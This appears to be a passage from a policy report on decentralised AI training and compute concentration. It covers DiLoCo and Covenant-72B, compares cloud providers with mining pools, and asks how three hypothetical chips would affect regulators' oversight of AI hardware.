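Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI on at least some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people for *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a Decentralization Research Center report, and found working alternatives to the dominant companies everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. They also argue that these alternatives can be worthwhile without matching the frontier. For example, a year-old model may serve a hospital well if it wants to summarise records privately.

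### Training across distant sites

Frontier training might become possible on scattered machines, but the usual method is impractical because every site would have to send an update for the whole model after each step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

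DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, greatly reduces this traffic. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends out only the overall change in its parameters. A second procedure combines the changes from all the sites into a new shared model, and each site starts again from there. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to a 500th and makes the model only slightly worse.

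*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the traffic further by shrinking each update. Each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 values, sent only the 64 largest in each block, and added the remainder to later updates. Each value sent took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, which made the updates about 146 times smaller. In a typical round, sites trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

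Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven parts and gave each contributor only one, so that people could contribute ordinary graphics cards. They also compressed the data passing between the parts about a hundredfold. The run lasted 40 days and continued without stopping as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from the company Prime Intellect. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, often a word or part of a word. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, a common estimate.

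| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in all |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 sites at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs |

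Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but it did worse on several tests of common sense.

Training a model across scattered sites wastes some computing power. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of available computing power as a central H100 cluster would have. Training with DiLoCo across eight sites is like losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight sites that researchers tested.

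The connections between training sites may not have to be very good. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. A small network needed only 5 bits per value instead of the usual 16, and its sites could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm. But errors in the few bits that set the scale for a whole group of values could ruin the run. The network had only 22,000 parameters, and the tests on language models were short, so the results don't show what a frontier model would need late in its training.

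### Replies to the case for scattering

Training over the internet still uses far less compute than frontier training. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely within the decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. Covenant-72B was trained on roughly 135 B200s, equivalent to about 310 H100s, or about a thousandth of what Anthropic rents at Colossus 1.

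Epoch AI used two earlier networks to judge how large such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough to train a frontier model in 2025. But Bitcoin grew that large by paying machine owners, and most of its hashrate now comes from industrial sites. A training network that paid enough to grow as large would probably attract industrial operators too. Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

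Large companies can also use these methods, so widely separated sites can still belong to one owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between hyperscalers that train across their own sites and communities that train over the internet with nobody in control. It notes that developers had already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google divides a training run into groups of chips that can continue when another group fails. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With 16 groups, the system spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% when all the chips had to advance together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method worked for a 12-billion-parameter model spread over four regions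 of the United States, with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

Prime Intellect, which helped pioneer training over the internet, has moved towards centralised computing and trained its INTELLECT-3 model in a central cluster. By autumn 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* was calling it a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that specialises in AI, and put its value at $1 billion.

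Used accelerators can't do much to spread ownership of compute while the world's stock grows so fast. If the stock keeps tripling every year, chips more than three years old will make up less than 4% of it. Owners also have little reason to sell their old chips when rental prices are rising. Eight H100s would draw 5.6 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can supply, so most buyers would need a server room.

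Thorn's prediction depends on frontier progress slowing down, which had not happened by late 2026. The market research firm Grand View Research expects AI on local devices to be worth $29.9 billion in 2026. That is about 3% of annual spending on AI data centres and chips, though the two figures measure different things. People who run a model at home still depend on whoever trained it. Developers of open models also need substantial compute, and they have much less of it than the leaders. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Small devices could make AI widely used while a few companies still decide what the best models can do.

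### Is a cloud provider like a mining pool?

A mining pool's operator controls what machines do without owning them. In cloud computing, the customers have this kind of control. Many customers depend on a few providers, which own or lease the machines, but the customers decide what to run on them. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's GPUs, OpenAI directs the work like a pool operator, and Microsoft supplies the machines like a pool member.

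A large mining pool has thousands of members who can leave at any time, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from a handful of owners under contracts that can last for years. These contracts protect them from an owner leaving suddenly, but losing one owner could still leave them without a large part of their computing power. Leaving is also hard for a developer, which has to find spare capacity elsewhere and may have to adapt its software to different chips.

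Cloud providers have more control when they sell access to another company's models. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI estimates that including the computing power used for this might add about 25% to OpenAI's total. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control how those machines are run. Microsoft's power still comes from owning the machines, whereas a mining pool operator doesn't need to own the machines in its pool.

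The closest equivalents to pools are the organisers of training over the internet. In the Covenant-72B run, members supplied the machines, and a program called a validator scored their updates to the model. On average about 24 members were active, and the validator accepted updates from at most 20 in each round. A pool can check a member's share by computing one hash, but the validator had to test whether an update improved the model on a sample of data. It also checked that the improvement was greater on the data assigned to that member than on other data, to catch members that had copied someone else's work.

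Agora also has a gatekeeper, which checks each newcomer's software and assigns the newcomer a part of the model. Its contributors have less power to leave than miners do, because each holds only one part and can't take a working model elsewhere. By contrast, members of Covenant-72B had the whole model, and its developers published it for anyone to use. If networks like these grew, their organisers could gain a great deal of control even if thousands of people owned the machines. In 2026 the organisers still directed only a tiny fraction of the world's AI compute.

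### Three hypothetical chips

Suppose a company invents a chip that does five times as much AI work per dollar as the best GPU. Its effect on concentration would depend on what the company did with it. The table compares a chip sold to anyone, one its maker keeps, and a small version cheap enough for homes. Because AI has no exact equivalent of mining pools, the last row covers whoever directs the machines' work.

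| Layer | Sold openly | Kept by its maker | Cheap enough for homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC or Samsung, probably serving the largest orders first | The same foundries, with the maker competing against Nvidia for capacity | The same foundries, possibly with older processes |
| Chip design | The maker takes most of Nvidia's customers | Nvidia keeps its outside customers, while other large companies try to match the chip | Makers of phone and computer chips can compete |
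| Machine ownership | Anyone with enough money, but large buyers first | One company | Millions of households |
| Sites | Large for training, any size for inference | The maker's own data centres | Homes and offices |
| Direction of the work | Developers, with more owners to rent from | The maker and any tenants it accepts | Users, developers of open models and organisers of joint training |

How much a regulator could see would also vary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings, trade data and physical inspections. Ansari cites estimates that chips able to record their own use securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

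The openly sold chip would follow Bitmain's path most closely. Its maker and foundry would gain the most, followed by the first buyers to receive it. Smaller cloud companies could buy it too, so developers would depend less on the hyperscalers. Regulators could count the chips as they left the foundry and require export licences, but would find them harder to track once buyers began reselling them. A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it among several cloud companies, which could notice this only if they shared their records. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

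Ownership of computing power would be most concentrated if a chip's maker kept the chip for itself. If five companies each spent the same amount on hardware, and one got five times as much computing power per dollar as each of the others, it would own 56% of their new computing power. It could train its own models first and choose which competitors to rent to. The other four would have a strong incentive to design a similar chip, so the advantage might last only a few years.

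Regulators would have only one company to watch, and its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. But they would have no sales to track, and cloud billing records don't cover what a company does on its own machines, so they would have to rely on the company's reports or send inspectors. The company's home government could demand access, but other governments would have little leverage unless they controlled something the company needed, such as the foundry.

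Chips for homes would spread ownership widely, and their users would gain privacy and avoid fees for many everyday tasks. The chips would be far less useful for training. If each household had one chip with a twentieth of an H100's speed, matching Colossus 1 would take six million households. If training across homes were as inefficient as Epoch AI estimates it would be across 10,000 sites, the number would rise to 36 million.

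Regulators could count these chips at the factory or the border but could hardly monitor what people did with them. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding such small-scale computing from compute governance. A government also could not stop this computing by closing a few large buildings, as China did with mining in 2021. The Covenant-72B run used only about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

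Frontier models would still come from large data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that multi-gigawatt sites are easy to track, although some people worry that distributed training could let companies abandon them. A regulator concerned about what people might do with a model at home would have to act before its developer released the parameters, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
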